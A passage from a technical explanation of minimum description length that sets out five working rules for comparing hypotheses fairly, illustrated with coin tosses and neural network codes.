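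The high correlation partly follows from how the measures are defined. The prequential length adds up losses on images that the network hasn't yet seen, so subtracting the training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap measured during training. The regret leaves out the architecture, the starting weights and the training method, because sender and receiver share them in advance. Leaving these out is fair when comparing networks with the same setup, but it would not be if someone had chosen an architecture because it suited these labels.

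### Working rules

No single code suits every problem, but the failures in these examples suggest five rules for comparing hypotheses.

1. Use one self-delimiting code for everything the receiver needs, including the prior, the architecture and the decoder, unless every candidate shares them. This prevents content from hiding in a parameter's digits or in the lengths of files. It also rules out comparing one network at 32 bits per weight with another under a prequential code.

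2. Fix the code, the list of models and the plan for collecting data before seeing the data. Otherwise, an analyst who sees seven heads can choose the parameter p², or a prior concentrated at 0.7 that brings the length down to 8.81 bits.

3. Use the data once. If an analyst updates the flat prior on the ten tosses and then encodes the same tosses with the result, they take 9.27 bits and the unknown bias appears to beat the fair coin. A receiver couldn't decode that message without already having the tosses. Fitting a cubic and then calling its coefficients fixed is the same mistake.

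4. Add up the probabilities of equivalent encodings under the fixed code, or use a method such as NML that ignores duplicates. A rule that scores only the shortest encoding penalises a hypothesis for arbitrary choices, such as the order of a network's units. If the full sum is out of reach, treat the shortest known encoding as an upper limit on the hypothesis's length, since a better search might find one as much shorter as the 870-bit Transformer.

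5. Repeat the comparison under several reasonable codes, and for prequential codes under several orders of the data. This keeps an accident of notation from deciding the result. With seven heads in ten tosses, the four codes for an unknown bias range from 9.95 to 11.03 bits, on both sides of the fair coin's 10, so the analyst should report no clear winner. With 70 heads in 100, all four give less than 92 bits against the fair coin's 100, and the analyst can reject the fair coin without first settling which code is best.
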